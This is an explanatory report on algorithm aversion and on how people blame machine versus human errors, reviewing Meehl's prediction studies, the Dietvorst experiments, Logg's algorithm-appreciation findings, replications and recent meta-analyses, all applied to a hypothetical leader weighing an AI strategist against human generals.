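# Algorithm aversion and unequal blame for machine and human errors

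## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a human who is equally good or worse. In this field, "algorithm" means any formula, statistical model or AI system that produces a forecast or recommendation, from a tally of points on a form to a large neural network. Researchers in a related area study how people assign blame when a machine errs, and whether they judge a human who makes the same error more gently or more harshly.

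Both lines of research are relevant to the following hypothetical case. A head of government has an AI strategist, an AI system that gives better military advice than the human general staff. Over two years of exercises and small operations, its recommendations have been right more often than the staff's, and the leader knows the figures. Last month it wrongly advised that an adversary would leave a border garrison as it was. The adversary reinforced the garrison, and soldiers died. Now the AI strategist and the chief of staff recommend different plans for the next operation, and the leader is about to choose the chief of staff's.

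The leader's choice to side with the staff may reflect bias or caution. A single error is weak evidence about a forecaster with a long record, so the leader may be overreacting. But the error may have exposed a weakness that will spoil the next plan too, in which case the choice is sensible. The leader may also expect the public to forgive a failure that the generals recommended and to show no mercy over a second failure by a machine that had already caused deaths. How much that fear influences the choice is a separate question from whether the choice is sound.

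### Formulas against experts

The leader's choice is puzzling because human experts usually do not beat formulas in the fields where researchers have compared the two. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) date the earliest comparison they know of to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 paroled offenders in Illinois, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two of the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted success, against 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and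 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. The psychiatrists had also left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed this study and others like it in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction "clinical" if an expert weighed the evidence mentally and "statistical" if a fixed procedure combined it. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later wrote that even the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was careful not to generalize too far, because nearly all the studies predicted success in training or schooling, relapse into crime,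 or recovery from a major psychosis.

One study in the book comes close to the leader's situation. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour, while an equation made the same forecasts from a test score and the student's high-school rank. Eleven counsellors did worse than the equation, and three did better, but not significantly. According to Pollock's extracts, counsellors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, so their corrections made the forecasts worse on balance. This is only weak evidence, because the result was of borderline significance and the counsellors were graduate students.

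A larger test, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined the results of 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. In the breakdown that Grove and Meehl had already published, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about level and 8 favoured the human. A study counted as favouring either side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The humans also had an advantage, because in most of the studies they had all of the formula's data and more, while no study gave the formula extra information. Experienced judges did little better than novices relative to the formula.

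These studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, treatment outcomes, success in training and employment, parole violation, violence, and the bankruptcy of firms. None covered war, and the closest topic in Grove and Meehl's list is how well people adjust to military life.

The 136 studies did not test whether the finding carries over from parole to strategy, so the AI strategist's superiority in the opening case has to be an assumption. Grove and Meehl answered a milder objection from clinicians, who said that a formula built in another clinic might not suit their own patients. They replied that a formula with a strong lead will probably stay ahead, unless there is a positive reason to think the new cases are extremely unlike the old ones. A war planner does have such a reason. Parole boards see thousands of broadly similar prisoners and learn within a few years who reoffended, whereas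 a head of government may face one major war, against an opponent who is trying to be hard to predict.

Every war may be unique, but that alone is a weaker reason to ignore the odds than it seems. Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one live round and another holding five. The prisoner should still choose the one with a single round, even though he will never play again. A leader who will fight only one war should care about the odds in the same way. Grove and Meehl do accept that it is difficult to choose the reference class, the group of past cases from which one takes the odds. For example, an AI strategist's record in border skirmishes may be a poor guide to the quality of its advice on an amphibious landing.

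Most professionals, meanwhile, kept making predictions in their heads, which made aversion a puzzle. Meehl returned to the subject in 1986 with a list of explanations, which Pollock reproduces: ignorance of statistics, fear of losing work, injured professional pride, attachment to a theory, a feeling that equations dehumanise people, confused ethics, and a general resentment of computers. The list does not include fear of blame for a wrong decision. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave experimental evidence for another explanation, that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

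### Overrides, aversion and automation bias

An override is a decision to act against a machine's recommendation. It is possible only in a disagreement case, where the human and the machine recommend different things. Grove and Meehl often heard colleagues insist that a good clinician "uses both" methods and need never choose between them. They replied with the example of Jones, who has applied to dental school. The equation predicts that he will do well, the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, and the school cannot both admit him and turn him away. They add that in most fields the two methods disagree in a sizable percentage of cases.

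Algorithm aversion is harder to establish than an override because it involves a comparison. We need to know what the leader would have done with the same plan from a human adviser whose record was no better than the machine's. A leader is not averse to algorithms if they would have rejected the plan whoever wrote it, or if they turn down a machine with a poor record in favour of generals with a good one.

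Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. The term comes from *Algorithm appreciation* by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found across six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Aversion is therefore not universal, and assuming it in the leader's case requires evidence.

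Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. It is easy to confuse with appreciation, which need not be a mistake. Someone who trusts a good weather model over a neighbour's guess, because it is a model, shows appreciation and makes no mistake. The same person shows automation bias if they keep trusting the model after half its weather stations have stopped reporting.

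### What can happen to a piece of advice

In this report, a machine's advice is "right" if following it would turn out better than following the human alternative, and "wrong" if it would turn out worse. A leader can follow or reject either kind of advice, which gives four possible results.

| | Leader follows the advice | Leader rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | The better plan goes ahead | The leader loses the better plan (the typical cost of algorithm aversion) |
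| Advice was wrong | The worse plan goes ahead (the typical cost of automation bias) | The override prevents a worse result |

In practice it can be hard to tell which cell a decision belongs in. Burgess could check the count and the psychiatrists against the same parolees, because a forecast on paper did not affect who reoffended. A military leader can try only one of the two plans, so if the leader takes the chief of staff's plan and it fails, nobody can be certain that the AI strategist's plan would have done better.

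Even if someone could fill in the table, an override rate would not reveal bias, because it does not show whether the overrides were in the upper or the lower right-hand cell. Take an invented example of 100 decisions with two options each. The machine is right in 70 and the staff in 60. Both are right in 50 and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the remaining 30, of which the machine is right in 20 and the staff in 10.

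A leader who always follows the machine gets 70 decisions right. A second leader overrides it ten times, in exactly the ten cases where the staff had the better answer, and gets 80. A third also overrides it ten times, picks ten cases where the machine was right, and gets 60. The second and third leaders have identical override rates, and one of them has done brilliantly. (The rate is 10% of all decisions or 33% of disagreement cases, so critics and defenders can each find a figure to suit them.)

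Even a very high override rate does not show how many overrides were mistakes unless we also know how accurate the machine was in the disagreement cases. If a leader overrides the machine in 25 of the 30 disagreement cases, at least 15 of those overrides rejected the better plan, because the staff were right in only ten. If the two scores were swapped, so that the staff were right in 70 decisions and the machine in 60, as many as 20 of the 25 overrides could have been correct.

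Even overrides that do great harm don't necessarily come from bias against machines. The leader may have had good reason for doubt, and an override is warranted if it was reasonable given what the decision-maker knew at the time, whatever the outcome. Or the leader may reject the generals' plans just as often, in which case the problem is stubbornness.

Decisions on which the AI strategist and the staff agree add equally to both scores, so the AI's lead must come entirely from the cases where they disagree. If each decision has two options, the AI must have been right in more than half of those cases. A leader who knows only the two records, and has no reason to think the next decision is unlike the earlier ones, therefore does best by following the AI every time. To justify an override, the leader needs to know something more about this particular disagreement. Last month's error might count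 if it came from a fault that also affects the new plan.

### Choice, belief and blame

Much writing on algorithm aversion does not distinguish between what people choose, what they believe about accuracy, and whom they blame afterwards. For example, in summarizing earlier research, Dietvorst and colleagues use one name for the findings that people often prefer human forecasts, give human input more weight, and judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. The last finding is about judging someone else's conduct, and a person could make that judgment while willingly using algorithms themselves. Citations have added to the confusion. Logg and colleagues note in a footnote that other writers have cited an influential paper, evidently the one by Dietvorst and colleagues, as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns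 the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

The experiments were more careful than the label "algorithm aversion" because they measured participants' choices and beliefs separately. In the first one, Dietvorst and colleagues had participants play admissions officers and predict how well business students would do. Participants chose whether their own estimates or a statistical model's would determine their bonus for ten forecasts, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Later, they answered questions about how much confidence they had in each method and how often they thought each came close to the right answer. The researchers could therefore identify participants who rated the model as more accurate but still bet on their own judgment.

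Blame hardly matters in a set-up like that, because a participant who chose badly lost at most ten dollars and had no public to face, whereas the leader does. The leader could believe that the AI strategist is the better adviser, admit it in private, and still go with the chief of staff because a failure would then be easier to survive. From outside, this leader looks like one who has lost faith in the machine. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the decision, because evidence of the machine's accuracy might win back a leader who has lost faith in it but would do little for one who already accepts that evidence and fears the inquiry after a failure.

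## How people lose confidence in a machine after it errs

The leader in the opening case had seen the AI strategist do well for two years before it got the garrison wrong. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people similarly watched a forecaster at work and then decided whether to rely on it. The researchers began with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late. The driver will probably go on trusting their own judgement, but many drivers would hesitate to use a satellite-navigation device again if it had made the same mistake. The experiments tested whether people behave this way when the machine is the better forecaster and money depends on the choice.

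### How the five studies worked

Study 1, the admissions-officer experiment from the previous section, had 361 participants at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. They read real applications from past MBA students, with details such as test scores, interview quality, work experience and salary. They then forecast each student's class percentile on a measure that combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and success at work two years later. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts from the same information.

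The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four conditions. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the true results. A third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's for all ten paid forecasts, and received no feedback during those ten.

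The later studies changed parts of this design. In Study 2, every participant saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the pay rule. In Studies 3a and 3b, participants recruited online ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as each state's population and number of major airports. After ten practice rounds, one forecast counted for money. It earned a dollar if exactly right and 15 cents less for each place it was off. Study 4 returned to the MBA students, but participants now chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

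| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the model | Average miss on the paid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students | Own forecasts | Model 22.1, human 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students | Own forecasts | Model 22.6, human 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | Model 4.5, human 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | Model 4.3, human 8.3 ranks |
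| 4 | 354 | MBA students | Another person's forecasts | Model 22.0, human 26.6 percentiles |

The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans' in every study. In forecasting MBA success, the model's forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the outcomes, compared with .16 for the human forecasts. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the humans, and the human forecasts had nearly twice as much error.

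In the MBA task, the model forecast better than the participants but was still inaccurate. It missed by about 22 percentiles on average, while someone who answered "50" every time would miss by 25 if the true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Its forecasts in Study 1 would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it came within five percentiles of the truth less than one time in five. Participants who watched it for 15 rounds saw it miss repeatedly, although their own forecasts were less accurate and worth only $1.38.

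### Fewer people bet on the model after watching it

In each of the four studies that varied what people saw, participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Study 3b is the largest. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online chapter that re-analyses its data, gives the number of people who made each choice. The table below combines those numbers with participants' answers about their confidence and expectations.

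| Study 3b | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw the model's forecasts | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the model | 54% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| Confidence in self (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| States the model would rank exactly right, out of 50 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| States they would rank exactly right themselves | 16.7 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 |

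Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model at work bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors had no detectable effect on people's choices.

The people who saw both the model and the human make forecasts are the closest match to the leader, who knows the AI strategist's record and the staff's. Of the 741 such people across the five studies, 610 (83%) saw the model do better than the human during practice. As a group, they were still among the least likely to choose the model. In most of the studies, the effect remained when the researchers counted only the people who had seen the model do better, so seeing it do worse than the human does not explain the effect.

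Study 2 showed that the choice also depends on how confident people are in themselves. Some participants earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than the usual five. They were less likely to choose the model than people under the other pay rules. They were about as confident in the model as everyone else, but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 on the five-point scale).

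### Confidence in the model and in the human

In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the studies, watching the model lowered confidence in it all four times, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

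That exception matters for the leader because Study 4 is the one in which the human forecaster was somebody else. Confidence in the stranger fell from 3.11 to 2.79 after participants watched the stranger's forecasts, and confidence in the model fell slightly more, from 3.30 to 2.86, after they watched the model's. Some of the asymmetry in the other studies may therefore come from people's reluctance to think less of themselves, which would not protect a chief of staff. Even so, participants in Study 4 who had seen both forecasters were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not seen the model's forecasts.

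Participants in Study 1 also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen neither forecaster's results guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves. Judging by the bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%, so both guesses were far too high. People who had watched only the model guessed 28% for it, which was closer to the truth but still too high, and 33% for themselves. They had learned that the model was worse than they thought, but had not drawn the same lesson about their own forecasts, which they had never seen tested.

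This explanation does not account for the people who saw both forecasters perform. They estimated the model's accuracy at 37% and their own at 32%, so on average they knew which forecaster was better, yet people in their position still mostly bet on the human. Confidence ratings don't fully explain the choice either. Among participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Most people seem to want the model to be clearly better before they will use it, and seeing it fail seems to reduce their willingness to use it by more than their reported loss of confidence would explain.

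### How strong the evidence is

Study 3a provides the weakest evidence of the five studies. The researchers compared people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model and found p = .030. A gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time if watching the model made no difference. When they kept only those who had seen the model forecast better, p rose to .111, above the customary limit of .05. The result was fragile, since this step removed only seven of 309 people.

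Dietvorst and colleagues explain in a footnote that similar studies run before Study 3a had given some weaker results, so they ran Study 3b, with more than twice as many people, to make sure that 3a was not a fluke. In the larger study, seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecasts (p = .002). The team ran more than the five main studies, and this large repeat is a better guide to the size of the effect than the most striking result. According to *Replication report resources*, a guide for students who want to repeat the experiment, the effect was about 14 percentage points in Study 3b and larger in Study 1. A drop of 14 points is enough to turn a majority for the model into a majority against it, but more than four in ten people still chose the model after seeing it err.

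The stakes were also low. Participants who bet on their own forecasts gave up an average of 40 cents over ten rounds in Study 1, and about 20 cents in Study 3b. People may enjoy backing themselves enough to accept that loss. For a related reason, *Not So Averse After All*, a study of managers' forecasting, departs from the usual experiment, which measures aversion by asking people to abandon their own forecast for the algorithm's. Study 4 partly addresses this concern because its participants had no forecasts of their own to defend. More people bet on the model there than in Study 1, although comparisons between separate experiments call for caution.

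Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about the leader. Participants who "saw the model err" watched 10 or 15 forecasts, nearly all of them wrong to some degree, whereas the leader is reacting to one disaster in a good record. The model's errors were also smaller than the human's. Remarkably, people still reacted more strongly to the model's errors, but a direct test of whether people lose confidence faster in a machine that makes the *same* mistake as a human would need two advisers with identical records.

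### Why an error might count for more against a machine

Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) proposed that people expect automated systems to be almost flawless. People know that humans make mistakes, so they learn little about a human adviser's ability from one mistake, whereas a mistake by a supposedly flawless machine suggests that something in it is broken. Logg and colleagues cite the 2002 work as further evidence that people turn to human judgement after an algorithm errs.

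Expectations of algorithms seem to be too high. In Study 3b, people who had not seen the model perform expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed six. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that predict loan defaults, repeat offending, the suitability of job applicants and health behaviour. Most respondents underestimated how many errors such algorithms make, and were willing to accept even fewer than they estimated.

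But the same people expected to get 17 states right themselves, when humans actually got about two. In proportion, they overrated themselves more than they overrated the model. Seeing their own forecasts halved their expectations of themselves, just as seeing the model's forecasts halved their expectations of it. If disappointed expectations were enough to make people abandon a forecaster, participants should have abandoned their own judgement too.

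In a more direct check, participants in Study 3a rated how well the model had done compared with their expectations, from 1 for "much worse" to 5 for "much better". Those who had watched it perform gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11, so it did about as well as they had expected. These ratings show no sign of disappointment, although participants gave them after making their choice and may have misremembered their expectations.

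Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for the idea that people accept the machine is better on average but pick the human because only a human might get the answer exactly right. In every condition where they asked, participants thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Even among participants in Study 3b who thought so, watching the model lowered the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

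**People tend to think that humans learn from mistakes better than machines do.** Someone who expects the chief of staff to learn from a failure, and the AI strategist to repeat its own, has a reason to forgive only the chief of staff. Participants in Studies 2 to 4 rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Average ratings for both were between 3.6 and 3.9, on a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant that the human was much better. Participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and at weighing information consistently.

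These ratings show that the belief is common, but not that it caused anyone to reject the model. Dietvorst and colleagues called the questions exploratory and did not vary whether the model could learn. The belief would also have been a poor reason to choose the human in their experiments, because the human had no opportunity to improve. Participants got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts in Study 1, and there was only one paid forecast in Studies 3a and 3b. The belief would be a better reason to prefer human staff in a long war, provided that the staff do learn and nobody corrects the AI strategist between operations.

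Dietvorst and Bharti argued in 2020 that people reject algorithms in uncertain fields because they have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less. The difference between a perfect forecast and a small miss matters a good deal to them, while the difference between a large miss and a very large one matters only a little.

An invented example shows how this can favour a worse forecaster. Forecaster A always misses by 4. Forecaster B is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half, so its average miss is 5 and A is more accurate on average. Suppose a person's displeasure grows with the square root of the miss. A causes a displeasure of √4 = 2 every time. B causes none half the time and √10, about 3.2, the other half, which averages about 1.6, so this person will prefer B.

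Such a preference would matter most where the future is hard to predict. Even the best algorithm will rarely be almost exactly right in those cases, so people will give it little credit for being less wrong than the alternative. War is hard to predict, so if the account also applies outside forecasting tasks, which is an inference, people would resist an AI strategist more than a program that schedules supply trucks.

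Diminishing sensitivity does not explain why people in Study 3b chose the human over the model, though it may explain why the model's lower average error impressed them so little. People who saw both forecasters believed that the model would rank more states exactly right than they would, so anyone hoping for a perfect answer should have chosen it. Yet 58% of them bet on themselves. The pay rule also gave them little reason to care about large errors, since any forecast seven or more places off earned nothing.

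### Attempts to repeat the finding

*Replication report resources* lists only one published replication of Study 3b, by Jung and Seiter in 2021, which used the same airline task and model. Of the participants who had seen neither forecaster at work, 67% bet on the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen both. In the original study, the figures were 54% and 42%. The drop was larger in the replication, mainly because more of the participants who had seen neither forecaster trusted the algorithm. The algorithm's errors were again smaller than the human's, so the replication confirms that people turn away from a better forecaster after watching it, but it does not show how they would react to equal errors.

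*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) came closer to an equal comparison of computer and human advisers. Participants made 14 forecasts in a scheduling task, each with advice from either a computer or a human. In the seventh round, the adviser gave bad advice. Participants advised by the computer quickly stopped using its advice, while those advised by the human were much more forgiving. In general, however, participants did not use human advice more than automated advice, and the difference appeared after the failure.

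This experiment resembles the leader's situation more closely than the MBA and airline studies do. The adviser fails once, at the same point in the series whether it is human or machine, and the person deciding whether to keep listening has no record of their own to defend against the machine's. But it is a small laboratory task with no lives at stake. If the result carries over to strategic command, the garrison error would damage the AI strategist's standing more than a similar error would have damaged the chief of staff's.

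*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a summary of two experiments published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. Aversion arose when the AI's error was larger than the error participants expected from a human, not merely when the AI did worse than they expected of it.

That is how a sensible person would behave, and it counts against the idea that people demand perfection from machines. It is harder to reconcile with Study 3b, where people turned away from a model that made about half as much error as they did. Dietvorst and colleagues had accepted that some margin of superiority would be enough to keep people's trust, and the two sets of results may differ on how large that margin has to be. For the leader, this implies that trust in the AI strategist might survive the garrison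 error if it outperforms the staff by a wide and visible margin, but might not if the margin is narrow.

Some research on algorithm aversion does not have participants watch an adviser fail and then choose again. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, studied how third parties react to errors by algorithms and by humans. Judging an error in this way is closer to the public's position after a failed operation than to the leader's before the next one. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had participants evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This agrees with the control group in Study 3b, where a small majority bet on a model they had never seen in action, but it does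 not show what would have happened if the algorithm had first made a conspicuous mistake.

Close replications are scarce across this field. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025), a blog post by a researcher who had read hundreds of the field's experimental papers, complains of small samples, vague theory and very little preregistration, which means publishing a plan of analysis before collecting data. By his count, fewer than 10% of the papers had made their data openly available. Dietvorst and colleagues did share their data, so others could recount the choices in Study 3b and arrive at the same result. Collins advises readers to change their minds only slightly after a single experiment until independent, preregistered replications agree with it. By that standard, the finding that people turn away from a better forecaster after watching it err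 is fairly well supported, with a large original study and a successful replication. There is less evidence that they forgive a human for the same error, and for a single failure by an adviser it comes largely from Prahl and Van Swol's experiment, which gave participants 14 rounds of scheduling.

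## What makes people accept or reject machine advice

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often give its advice more weight than a person's, as Logg and colleagues found in several tasks. They asked 119 academics, recruited through a mailing list for judgement and decision-making researchers and through personal requests, to predict the result of one of the experiments. On average, the academics expected participants to give human advice about 14 percentage points more weight than an algorithm's, but participants had given the algorithm's advice about 11 points more.

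### How much weight people give to advice

In these experiments a participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a second estimate. The weight on advice is the fraction of the distance towards the advice that the participant moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, which is 20 pounds higher. If the participant then settles on 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.45. If they settle on 149, that weight is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.30. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

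Those two weights are the averages from the first experiment, which had 202 participants. Everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Participants who read that an algorithm had produced it gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study gave it 0.30. Only the label can explain the difference. Both labels were true, because the algorithm only averaged 415 people's guesses.

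The same thing happened when 215 people predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 for the algorithm, 0.21 for people) and when 286 people predicted how attractive and funny someone would find a possible date (0.38 for the algorithm, 0.26 for people). In another experiment, 39 of 52 participants chose to get advice from an algorithm rather than from one other participant. That result is less striking because a single stranger's guess is poor evidence, so choosing the algorithm may have been ordinary good sense.

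Participants still used too little advice of either kind. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, averaging it with one's own estimate (a weight of 0.5) is usually best, but earlier research found that people move only 30 to 35% of the way toward it. An average of 415 guesses should get more weight than one person's guess. The algorithm label therefore made people more accurate in the photograph task, but only because the advice was nearly perfect. Nobody tested whether participants would have resisted inaccurate advice with the same label.

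### Why this can be true alongside the 2015 results

Logg's participants tended to favour the algorithm's advice, and they used it without first learning how accurate it had been. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model perform also tended to favour it.

The studies differ in the alternative to the algorithm, which for most of the 2015 participants was their own forecasts. Logg and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving 403 people the airline-passenger task from 2015. Some participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and others between the algorithm's and another participant's. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate, so some of what looks like distrust of machines is confidence in oneself. Self-confidence can't explain all of it, because in one of the 2015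 studies people turned away from the model in favour of a stranger.

Whether people appear to accept or reject an algorithm also depends on how their trust is measured. A participant who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and other people's advice 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation, yet still trusts their own first guess more than either. If they had to choose a single forecast, they might well choose their own. The same attitude can therefore look like appreciation when participants weight advice and like rejection when they must pick one forecast. The leader who must pick the AI strategist's plan or the chief of staff's also faces an all-or-nothing choice, but neither plan is the leader's own.

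Some evidence does not fit this reconciliation. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 87 people made a series of forecasts and received bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. The experiment did not confirm any aversion immediately after the bad advice, and the estimates suggested that appreciation of the algorithm grew over time. An experiment of that size can easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the result does not fit easily with Prahl and Van Swol's finding that people quickly stopped using a computer's advice after one failure, and the reaction to a single error is less settled than either experiment alone suggests.

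The last of Logg's experiments is the most relevant to a head of government because it included 70 national security professionals whose work includes forecasting. They relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this made them less accurate. The appreciation of algorithms found among online volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how generals and ministers behave. The comparison does not establish algorithm aversion, though, because experienced forecasters may discount advice from everyone.

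### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

In 2025, three research teams published meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments. They express each result as an effect size called Cohen's d. This is the average response to an AI minus the average response to a human in the same role, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much responses vary from person to person. A negative d means people responded less favourably to the AI.

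In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments on consumers and found that people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to humans. Across 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants, the average d was −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If people rate their trust from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the AI scores about 0.3 points lower. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who rated the AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the human about 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

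In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) found a similar average of −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08), based on 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and the middle half lay between about −0.43 and 0.26, so many experiments found that people preferred the AI. Li and colleagues estimate that 93% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average alone is of little use for predicting how people will respond in any one setting.

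Both teams found that aversion is shrinking. Zehnle and colleagues report that it approached zero in the most recent years, most clearly in people's judgements of how competent AI is. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by about 0.02 per year. At that pace, an average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years, though the pace may not hold.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain why results differ so much. They used 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a summary from MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers. They argue that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than a human at the task and think the task needs no personal treatment. Sales forecasting meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains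 but not others*. Diagnosing skin cancer fails the second, because even where the AI is at least as accurate, patients want a doctor who will consider their circumstances.

Coders rated each task on both dimensions. In one version of the analysis, the researchers split the tasks at the median rating and found these average effects:

| | Higher perceived AI capability | Lower perceived AI capability |
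|---|---|---|
| Less need for personal treatment | +0.20 | −0.70 |
| More need for personal treatment | −0.36 | −0.40 |

The pattern fits the theory, since only one cell is positive, but the exact effect sizes are less dependable. In a version of the analysis that leaves out eight outliers, the −0.70 becomes −0.47. Even in the positive cell, the 80% prediction interval runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could still find aversion there. The ratings also came from coders, who may have seen the tasks differently from the participants.

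The teams disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, while MIT Sloan's summary reports that people were more likely to appreciate AI in a physical form. This dispute hardly affects an AI strategist, which is a program, but it suggests that conclusions about what makes people accept AI can depend on which studies a team includes and how it sorts them.

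A negative effect in these analyses may not be algorithm aversion, because many experiments compare an AI with a doctor or a recruiter without telling participants that the two are equally accurate. The table's right-hand column mostly covers people who had some reason to doubt the AI. The −0.36 effect is closer to true aversion, because in that case people tended to reject an AI that coders considered relatively capable.

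### From consumers to commanders

We can only infer how these findings apply to strategic advice, because the experiments mostly tested consumers, patients, job applicants and online volunteers. Only 7 of the 287 effect sizes in Li and colleagues' analysis came from real-world settings rather than hypothetical scenarios. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic experiments, so laboratory results may overstate resistance among people who use these systems in practice.

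On Qin's account, much depends on whether the leader sees the AI strategist as more capable than the staff. Two years of good results should have convinced the leader that it was, before the garrison error. If planning an operation also seems impersonal, like forecasting sales, the leader starts in the one cell where people prefer AI. A single conspicuous failure could move the case into the right-hand column, even if the system is as accurate as before. Li and colleagues likewise found that acceptance was much higher when people saw the AI as superior (an increase of 0.475 with the other factors held constant), although only 21 of their effect sizes involved such an AI.

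It is less clear whether strategy needs "personal treatment". The idea comes from patients and customers who want to be recognised as individuals. A leader is not in that position, but may feel that this war, adversary and coalition are unlike any others, and that only people who know them can advise on them. The soldiers who would carry out the plan, and their families, may see it differently. MIT Sloan makes a similar point about hiring, where a recruiter may think ranking applications is impersonal while the applicants find it very personal. A leader could therefore be comfortable with the AI strategist even if the public is not.

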